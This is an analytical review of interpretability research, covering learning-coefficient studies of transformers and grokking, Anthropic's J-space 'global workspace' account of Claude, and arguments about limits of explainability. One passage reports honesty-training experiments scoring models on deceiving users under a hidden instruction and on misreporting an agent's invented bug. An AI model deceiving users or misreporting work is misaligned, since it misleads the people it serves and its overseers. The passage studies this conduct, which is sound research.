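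If a model has d weights and the loss is quadratic in all of them, λ is d/2. In neural networks it is usually lower, because weights can make one another irrelevant. For example, suppose a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b contributes ab to the output, but should contribute nothing. If the loss is (ab)², either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, and λ is ½. If both weights had to be zero, as with the loss a² + b², λ would be 1.

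λ is the same for any choice of weights that gives the same model. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the sum of the squared weights, but not λ or what the network computes.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

The learning coefficient also helps to determine which solution a Bayesian statistician would prefer. She would give each possible setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the data. For n examples, the total probability of the region around a solution depends on its free energy,

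F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss and log is the natural logarithm. A lower free energy means a higher probability. Fit matters more as the data grow, because n increases much faster than log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 179 and 307, so the simple solution is more probable. With 100,000 examples, the free energies are about 11,115 and 10,345, so the complex solution is more probable. The switch happens at about 19,800 examples. If both solutions had the same loss, the simple one would be more probable for any large number of examples.

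Such a switch is a phase transition. It happens as the number of examples grows, but ordinary training updates one set of weights step by step, usually on a fixed dataset. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the Bayesian theory as an analogy for training and states that the general connection between the two is not yet understood.

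### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLP neurons. They estimated its learning coefficient at many points during training, smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. These boundaries divided training into five stages.

The researchers then looked for changes in the model's behavior and components. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer sequences. Heads that attend to the previous token formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and the model became better at using earlier parts of the text. After that, the model changed little. Other training runs produced similar stages.

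They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best guess that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of input it had seen in training. In this model, the learning coefficient showed clear boundaries between these stages, but standard measures of the loss's curvature did not.

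The study is an example of developmental interpretability, which tries to understand networks by studying how they change during training. It shows that the coefficient can indicate when something important happens. It does not show that changes in the coefficient cause the model to develop, and the published version replaces "Drives" in the title with "and". The researchers could not have identified the induction heads from the curve alone, and did so by measuring what individual components did.

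### One coefficient for each head

To connect the coefficient to individual components, Wang and colleagues held all weights fixed except those of one head and estimated how precisely that head's weights had to be set. They did this for every head in the same kind of two-layer model throughout training, which gave a curve for each head. The curves were similar at first and then separated. A clustering algorithm with no information about what the heads did sorted the curves into groups that matched the heads' types, such as induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token.

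The values were also what one would expect of a measure of complexity. In the second layer, heads that memorised many common token sequences had higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets. A table of memorised sequences takes longer to describe than a rule.

Wang and colleagues then estimated the coefficients on computer code instead of the model's usual training data. Two induction heads with almost identical coefficients on the usual data had different coefficients on code, which suggested that one had specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers ablated each head and looked at the examples where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these examples tended to involve more punctuation and other structural patterns. The ablations thus supported the difference suggested by the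 coefficients, although some of the evidence comes from examples that the researchers judged by eye.

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how each head would respond to a small change in the training data, such as a little more legal text. They call this response a susceptibility and relate it to a rate of change of the head's learning coefficient. They estimate it for a particular token by making small random changes to the head's weights and comparing the model's overall loss with its loss on that token. The head probably helps to predict the token if the two losses tend to rise together more than is typical, and probably suppresses it if the token's loss tends to fall when the overall loss rises.

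They applied this to a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. This gave a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in the table.

The strongest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mainly reflected where words begin and end. It accounted for 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. In all four training runs examined, the next pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. A third pattern was partly related to matching brackets.

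This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about circuits. But earlier work had already identified the induction circuit, and recovering a known circuit is easier than discovering an unknown one. The pattern that matched the circuit accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so a researcher who did not already know about the circuit might have ignored the pattern.

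Both studies needed more than a single number for the whole network. The learning coefficient became useful for finding structure when the researchers estimated it separately for each head, and susceptibilities add a value for each combination of head and token. These values are more useful for choosing and comparing components than as a replacement for studying them.

### Is grokking a phase transition?

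Grokking, the late jump in a network's accuracy on unseen examples, seems well suited to a theory about competing solutions. Varma and colleagues appealed to the efficiency of solutions, which they measured by how large the weights are. The learning coefficient offers a different measure of efficiency, based on how precisely training has to set the weights.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on modular addition, using networks with two layers of weights in which each hidden unit squares its input. The main experiment trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, once for each of 100 random seeds.

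The networks quickly reached high accuracy on the training examples but still did poorly on unseen ones. The learning coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved sharply. The researchers estimated the coefficient from the training examples alone, yet it reflected a change that training accuracy did not show. They interpret the fall as a move from a complex solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises.

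Cullen and colleagues also measured the average curvature of the loss. Until the end of the transition, it rose and fell with the learning coefficient, so this simpler measure would have tracked grokking about as well. After accuracy levelled off, the coefficient kept falling and then plateaued, while the curvature began to increase. They suggest that the network needed fewer independent directions in its weights but became more sensitive to changes along those that remained.

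The paper also derives formulas for the coefficient, but they do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower one, so the evidence that the coefficient falls during grokking comes from the measurements. For a modulus p and K hidden units, the formula for memorising gives at most ½pK, while the one for generalising gives ½K(3p − 1). In the main experiment, these are 27,136 and 80,896, so the formula for generalising gives the higher value. The formulas are not strictly comparable, because the one for memorising keeps the first layer's weights fixed. Cullen and colleagues also say that their figure for generalising is only a reference value, and that the true one would be lower if the network effectively used fewer units. The value would fall below 27,136 only if the network effectively used no more than 343 of its 1,024 units.

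In further experiments, networks of every width eventually generalised, but the final coefficient increased in proportion to the number of hidden units. A low coefficient is therefore not a general sign that a network has found the right method, and researchers have to compare solutions within one architecture to interpret it.

Grokking can be described as a phase transition without using the learning coefficient. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two simple models exactly, calculating the probability that grokking occurs and the distribution of times at which it does. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) develops a theory for networks in which training changes both layers. It describes grokking as a first-order transition, which is an abrupt change from one state to another,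 like water freezing. A jump in accuracy alone does not establish a phase transition, since it could have other causes, but these theories make the term precise for particular models.

The Bayesian theory does not yet predict when a network will grok. It compares solutions for a given number of examples, but in the experiment this number stayed the same and only the amount of training increased. Cullen and colleagues use the theory to identify which solution is statistically preferable, and state that the training dynamics determine when the network reaches it.

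### How reliable are the estimates?

Researchers cannot calculate the volume of good weights directly for a network with millions of parameters. Instead, they start from the trained weights and repeatedly make small random changes, with a pull towards low loss and a further pull back towards the starting point. They then estimate the coefficient as

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights),

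where β controls how strongly the procedure favours low loss. If good weights are plentiful, the procedure keeps finding them and the estimate is low. For a single weight with a loss of w², an ideal sampler that searched freely would give exactly ½.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports tests of this estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions and whose true coefficients are known. Some runs failed because the sampled weights moved off to extreme values. Wang and colleagues say that estimates can be accurate where the true value is known, but that nobody can guarantee this for transformers. They trust the order of two attention heads' coefficients more than the values. The estimator also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, when researchers most want to use it.

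The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tries a range of step sizes and looks for a plateau, where changing the step size does not change the estimate. Without this check, errors may go unnoticed. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares two samplers on the heads of a transformer and warns that the standard one can give plausible but inaccurate results. The alternative, which adjusts the step size for each weight, was more stable and returned no number when it failed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (December 2025) still calls measuring the coefficient "extremely non-trivial".

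The main results for language models come from networks with about 3 million parameters, roughly 58,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Wang and colleagues estimated similar quantities in a model with 70 million parameters, according to Baker and colleagues, who expect no major obstacles to scaling up further. The main difficulty they see is that each component needs its own set of samples. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so covering them at a single point in training would take 144 sets.

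## How precise is the claim that language models have a global workspace?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give the most developed system-level account of a large language model so far. They studied the company's Claude models and argue that a small set of internal representations, the J-space, holds the concepts that a model can report and reason with, while most of its processing takes place elsewhere. The account is precise about how to compute this set and what should happen when someone changes it, but less so about what makes it a "workspace", because that depends partly on a comparison with the brain.

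The claim draws on global workspace theory, which goes back to Bernard Baars in the 1980s. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise the theory, whose neural version they helped to develop. According to the theory, the brain's many specialised processors, such as those for vision and language, work in parallel and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors, so that the person can talk about it or reason with it. The workspace can hold little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it, and the one that succeeds does so suddenly, which the theory calls ignition. Gurnee and colleagues ask only whether some representations in language models play a similar role, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

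### From derivatives to words

People can usually put consciously accessible thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps.

1. They run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's stream at that position and all later ones. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
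2. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result, and apply the model's final matrix to get token scores. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

This gives every token in the vocabulary one direction per layer, called its J-lens vector. The further an activation extends in that direction, the higher the token scores.

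Averaging over contexts is supposed to separate a general disposition to say a word from effects peculiar to one context, but it can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average is 0, so the lens misses this direction even though it affects the score in every context.

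Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of the Jacobian lens, such as one that holds attention patterns fixed, and got similar results. They also compared it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final matrix directly to a middle layer. On six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens listed that concept more reliably. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions disturbed the model's answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions.

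### How many vectors may combine?

A model has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so J-lens vectors can usually be combined to produce any activation whatsoever. To pick out something smaller, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the points of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k,

where the v's are any k of the J-lens vectors and no coefficient is negative. For any activation, the nearest such point is its J-space component, and what remains is the non-J-space component.

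The choice of k can greatly change the J-space. For three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the J-space is three rays if k is 1 and the whole plane if k is 2, because each pair of vectors covers the sector between them. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments. They usually keep it at 25 or below because, when they rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors one at a time, they found that after about 25 vectors, adding another helped no more than adding a random direction, although this number varied from context to context.

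The text of the formal definition in the paper's appendix allows only non-negative coefficients, but the distance formula projects onto all combinations, including negative ones. In the example with k = 1, this would turn the three rays into three full lines. The ambiguity is easy to fix, and readers can notice it only because the account is explicit enough to check.

### Report and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues look for five functional properties of a workspace. The first is that the model can report what is in it. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the activation's coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

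This is unsurprising because the vectors are by definition directions that make the model say words. The researchers also tested whether other activity representing the same concept would work as well. They recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about a concept, subtracted its average activity for other concepts, and split the result into its J-space and non-J-space components. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each component, scaled to the same size.

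The researchers ran a similar test for the second property, that the model reasons with the contents of the J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without outputting "spider". When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed to 6. For the full test, they derived a direction for each unspoken concept from prompts that implied it in different ways, and split that direction too.

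| What the researchers swapped | Model names the new item | Model gives the answer implied by the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Non-J-space component | 5% | 28% |
| Non-J-space component, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the reasoning task, the implied answer had to be the model's most likely output.

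The last column is the best evidence for the account. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, yet the small J-space component had more effect than the rest of the representation. The rest lost most of its effect when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space.

Swapping the "spider" vector took effect earlier than swapping the answer, 8, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the idea that the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer, because then both swaps should work at the same depth. The lens also avoids the main problem with flexible alignment maps, which can learn to make a false hypothesis fit, because researchers compute it once from general text and don't train it to make any particular swap succeed.

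### Control over what enters

The third property is that the model can control what is in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in its lens. When it was instructed to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the target almost never appeared.

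The evidence for control is weaker than these examples suggest, because merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept also made little difference. The best evidence for control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant.

A further experiment tested whether such instructions change the rest of the model's activity. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. This moved the word "python" up the lens readout by several standard deviations. A separate measure of whether the code was Python, with the J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Real Python code, and real examples of the other properties tested, moved this measure by three to six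 standard deviations. The instruction seems to have changed what was in the J-space without changing how the model represented the code.

### Flexible use and selectivity

If the J-space is shared, different parts of the network should be able to use the same representation. In the fourth test, the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", and the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. They made such swaps for countries, months, animals and numbers, asking four kinds of question about each. The model gave the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when the swap was at double strength. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers.

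Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representations of them may not line up with the vectors for number words. Either could be true, but the experiment cannot count against the account if a failed swap only shows that the concept was somewhere else. The researchers partly avoid this problem by measuring how strongly the original concept is present in the lens before the swap, a measurement that predicted success well. They could make the test stricter by fixing a threshold in advance and stating how often swaps above it must succeed.

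The final functional property is selectivity, which means that routine processing should not need the J-space, even when it uses the same information. The researchers gave the model eight passages and, in the J-space, swapped the name of each passage's language for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

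An experiment with line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues a text with lines of equal length must track how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the 40s for numbers in the 60s did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

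The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and tested the model on fourteen tasks. The procedure covers a limited range of layers and spares words that the intact model was likely to say next, so Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates it by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. Even this partial removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the strongest setting, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. The model did much better on mathematics problems if it could write out its working, as one would expect if the J-space otherwise holds the intermediate steps.

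The pattern across the tasks might instead reflect whether a task requires the model to produce something new. Most of the tasks on which performance held up, such as multiple choice and finding an answer in a passage, involve selecting from what is already in the prompt. Many of those on which it dropped, including translation, summarising and trivia questions, require new text. Vectors that dispose a model to say words might matter for producing those words whether or not the vectors form a workspace. Leaving the vectors for likely next words intact reduces this problem, but the model may need other words later in its answer. The Spanish and line-length experiments are therefore better evidence for selectivity than the fourteen tasks.

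The researchers suggest that not needing the J-space could define "automatic" processing in a language model. But the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

### Layers and capacity

The J-space's structure is supposed to explain how it can play this role. The J-space works as a workspace only in a band of middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before this band, lens readouts are mostly noise, and after it they mainly show the next token. Within the band, the same concepts tend to persist from one position to the next.

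These measurements all use the lens, so the early layers might contain reportable concepts that it cannot detect. To check the boundary independently, the researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors,

(1 − α) × vector for B + α × vector for A,

and gradually increased α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activity moved gradually from B towards A. From around the start of the band, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This test does not depend on the lens and suggests that something does change at about that depth. But the change is not confined to the J-space, since activity outside it also sharpened, though somewhat later. Most of the sharpening happened between 21% and 42% of the way through, so it began well before the proposed boundary.

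The second structural property is limited capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they explain no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random vectors would. When the model read a list of unrelated words, however, only about six of them appeared anywhere in the band at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read only the first few. It seems to have represented the category through the words that belong to it. "Capacity" can therefore mean 25 vectors, six words or one general idea, and anyone making a claim about it has to specify which.

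### Are J-lens vectors unusually well connected?

The third structural property is that J-lens vectors have unusually strong and broad connections to the rest of the network. In the middle of the band, the next MLP layer amplifies them about ten times as much as random directions. It gives no such boost to the vectors that individual neurons write to the stream.

Part of this difference may follow from how the researchers define the vectors. A J-lens vector points in the direction in which a small change would most increase a word's average score, and later layers are likely to amplify such directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, later layers multiply the first by 10 and leave the second unchanged, and a word's score is the sum of the results. The word's J-lens vector is then (10, 1), which lies almost entirely along the amplified coordinate. A vector defined in the same way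 for nearly any other output would also lie mostly along that coordinate, even if the output didn't correspond to a word.

A useful control would replace the words' output vectors with random ones and pass those back through the same averaged matrix. If the resulting directions were amplified just as much, the amplification would have little to do with words. The researchers compared J-lens vectors with randomly rotated copies when they studied attention heads, but rotation turns the vectors away from the directions to which the network is most sensitive, so that comparison does not show whether the amplification depends on words.

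An ablation provides better evidence. The researchers switched off the 1% of heads in the band that most strongly and faithfully copied J-lens vectors from one position to another. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. But when they injected a concept into the J-space and asked the model whether it noticed anything, it reported the concept 9% of the time, down from 54% with the heads on. Switching off the random heads did not reduce this rate. The copying heads therefore seem particularly important for carrying J-space contents to where the model reports them.

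Gurnee and colleagues do not report these measurements for a network with random weights, so the band of layers and the strong connections could partly reflect the architecture. They found that the J-space exists before a model learns to act as an assistant, but do not know when it first appears in training.

### Training on reflections that never take place

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

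1. They collected ten thousand unfinished tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
2. There they inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection. They did not train it on the tasks themselves.

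The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. In the other, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). Finally, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" that had become more prominent after training.

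| Test | Original model | After training | Original model, vectors removed | Trained model, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the vectors eliminated most of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, as the account predicts. On the second test, removing them made both models more dishonest. The difference between the two models fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement must have come about another way, perhaps through words missing from the researchers' list.

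This is a strong kind of test, because the account predicted a change in behaviour that the researchers had not directly trained. But training a model to write thousands of reflections about honesty might make it more honest even if it had no workspace. Researchers could measure how much the result depends on attaching the reflections to tasks by comparing it with training on the same principles in another form, such as essays unrelated to any task.

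### A system-level account built from components

The J-space is a joint property of many components, but the researchers found and tested it with the usual tools of mechanistic interpretability. They calculated derivatives, swapped parts of activations, ablated heads and examined individual neurons. They also used the lens to interpret particular components, such as an attention head that attends from British spellings like "colour" to nearby earlier mentions of countries like Australia, and passes on information about the country.

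They also drew a graph of how Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with J-lens vectors as its nodes. The intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in order, followed by the answer, 49. There was also a node for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also gave 70, because the model still had to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 gave 133, because the model still had to double the number before adding 7. The graph therefore represents both the intermediate values and the operations the model applies to them.

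It does not explain how the model gets from one value to the next. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. Most of the influence on the answer also came from activity that could not be labeled in the graph. A full explanation would have to include the circuits that do this work and whatever determines which results enter the J-space. The researchers have not identified the latter.

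The account still goes beyond a list of circuits because it makes a general claim about how they exchange results. If two circuits both use the concept "France" in a flexible task, a single swap of "France" for another concept should redirect both. Researchers can test this without knowing how either circuit works.

Anthropic's researchers carried out the main experiments on their own models, whose weights are not public, but Anthropic has released code for the method and helped to set up a demonstration on open models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to respond, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. It is still unclear how widely the other findings apply. Even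 among Claude models, swapping the unspoken step in a two-step question worked 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### How much depends on the brain?

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research and find many parallels with the human workspace, but they also identify several differences. In the brain, loops between regions keep a thought active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its units with all the model's other processing. Its 25 active vectors exceed the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, although the experiments with word lists suggest a smaller difference.

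Some of these differences may not affect what the model can do. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and the model can continue its reasoning by reading its own output. Gurnee and colleagues add that they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors. The theory introduced the workspace to connect such processors. Without evidence of them, the experiments support the claim that many computations share a common format, which is weaker than the claim that the model has the architecture the theory describes.

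It is also uncertain whether contents compete to enter the workspace. When the prompt asked the model to keep two concepts in mind, both appeared at the same position about as often as expected by chance. But at positions where either a concept or the answer to an arithmetic problem was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The answer also appeared in fewer trials overall, falling from 95% to 72%. This interference depends on the task, so it is not the general bottleneck that global workspace theory describes in people.

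Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that the paper had not demonstrated ignition. They were in contact with one of its authors during its revision, and the final version includes new analyses, including the test that mixes two countries. They consider these results encouraging but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". The mixture test shows that the model settles on one of two countries, but it doesn't show whether a weak signal either enters the workspace or stays out. To test this, they propose showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast. The response in earlier layers should grow steadily, while the J-space representation should switch on suddenly at some threshold.

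That experiment would test a prediction specific to the theory. Many of the other results would be just as interesting if the researchers had called the J-space "a set of widely shared, verbalisable representations". They define "workspace-like" by the five functional properties but do not say how strongly a model must show each one, so it is unclear whether a 40% success rate in the test of flexible use counts for or against the claim.

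The researchers also regard the J-space as an incomplete approximation of the workspace, partly because each vector stands for a single token. "Blackmail", for instance, shows up only as "black". A second method, which uses the model's average activity just before it says a given word, can detect longer words but sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer too early. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't specify how the model relates these concepts. The researchers propose a way to measure the distance between two candidate workspaces, but they have no independent definition of the true one. Experiments can therefore show that a claim about the J-space is wrong, but someone defending a claim about the workspace behind it can explain a failed experiment by assuming that the lens missed something.

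## Are there limits that no better method can remove?

A better lens might close some of the gaps in the J-space account, but some critics argue that other gaps would remain however good the methods became. They say a large network is too complex to summarise, takes too much computation to search, is too hard to predict without running it, or is too messy to prove anything about. There is a real limit behind each argument, but it usually applies to a more ambitious goal than researchers need, such as a short description that is right about every input. Most of the same limits apply to system-level accounts.

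### Terabytes and paragraphs

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field's aims conflict, because researchers want a description of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. They reason that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job.

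A counting argument shows that most functions have no short description. A kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so texts of that length can distinguish at most 2^8192 functions. A function that takes 14 bits, less than two letters of ordinary text, and answers yes or no has 2^14 = 16,384 possible inputs, so there are 2^16384 such functions. At most one in 2^8192 of them has a one-kilobyte description. The full table of answers for any of these functions takes up two kilobytes, and for almost all of them it cannot be compressed to half that size.

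However, trained networks are not typical functions. The outputs of a typical function are like independent coin tosses, so knowing 10,000 of them doesn't help predict the rest. A network that does well on inputs it did not see in training must have learned some regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute this regularity to the world, which gives the training data structure that models can learn. For example, addition modulo 100 has a table of 10,000 entries, but a description of the trigonometric circuit covers them all in a few lines.

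*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) is one of the two studies that proposed conflicting mechanisms for the same model. It attributes the success of such toy projects largely to the emergence of a distinct circuit that reflects the true nature of the task. Even so, the researchers found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident of their conclusions, so a short description of a model may exist and still be hard to find.

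Most networks probably follow a rule with exceptions. Suppose a network obeys a simple rule on 99% of the 14-bit inputs. An exact description would have to list the 164 exceptions, which takes 287 bytes at 14 bits each, so the rule and the exceptions could still fit into a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about such exceptions, which they call edge cases. They believe that much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise there. For inputs as varied as ordinary text, the list of exceptions could be enormous. Nobody knows how long it would be for a large language model, and we cannot find out by counting all possible functions.

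Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, especially through representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. But each pattern is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, so it cannot hold terabytes of edge cases either. A system-level account is usually short because it omits most of the behaviour, and a mechanistic account can be shortened in the same way.

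Sometimes a short description of the whole network is enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions 1990s studies of recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. Researchers grouped a network's internal activity into a set of states and modelled its decisions as those of a finite automaton. This could describe the whole network because its behaviour was simple enough.

### What the complexity gap theorem proves

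Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the compression argument into a theorem. He measures the complexity of a function f by K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. The "complexity gap" theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The model is a function f from inputs to outputs, and some finite program computes it.
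2. An explanation is another function, g, with the same possible inputs and outputs.
3. The explanation is simpler, in that K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs.

It follows that f and g differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the third assumption.

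The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only one disagreement, perhaps on an input that nobody will ever use. It also concerns the complexity of the function, not the size of the file, and a terabyte of weights could compute something simple. Rao notes that nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

The second assumption, that an explanation must be a complete substitute for the model, matters most for the comparison with system-level accounts. "This network never outputs a negative number" is not a substitute, so it can be short and still true of every input. The same goes for the explanation from a transformer's missing paths and the efficiency account of modular addition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most system-level accounts, but it also doesn't apply to a circuit that explains a single behaviour.

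A short program is also not necessarily a good explanation. The script that trains a modular-addition network is only a few kilobytes long and, with its random seed, reproduces the network exactly, apart from differences between machines. The network is therefore simple by Rao's measure, but the script contains nothing about the angles and cosines the network uses to add.

Rao also makes the stronger claim that almost all yes-or-no functions chosen at random are so irregular that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right as stated, because a description that lists three quarters of the answers, with "no" for the rest, is wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. His proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

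### Weights as a program

The number of inputs creates a further difficulty. Rao describes a function by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and recording one value for each. If the function has d inputs, its output changes at a rate of at most L, and we can tolerate an error of δ, this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d boxes. With 64 inputs and ten divisions of each, there would be 10^64 boxes.

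Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) had already suggested a way around this. A network's weights are a finite description that does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so researchers can study the weights instead of describing the network box by box. For a network with 64 inputs and a million 16-bit weights, the weights take up two megabytes. Olah compares them to a compiled program. A programmer can work out how such a program behaves on a vast range of inputs by reading the code, without trying each input, but she has to divide the program's memory into variables that she can understand separately. Olah considers a similar division of a network's activity essential.

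Olah agrees with the critics that the explanation will not be short, and he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. But people do eventually understand compiled operating systems, which also have no short explanation, so size alone need not prevent understanding. The comparison is weaker evidence about trained networks, because nobody designed them to be understood in pieces.

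Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a more radical claim.

1. A full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
2. Such a set of rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program from the 1980s that applies if-then rules supplied by specialists.
3. Expert systems are much less capable than language models.
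4. So no set of human-readable rules can capture the abilities that make language models valuable.

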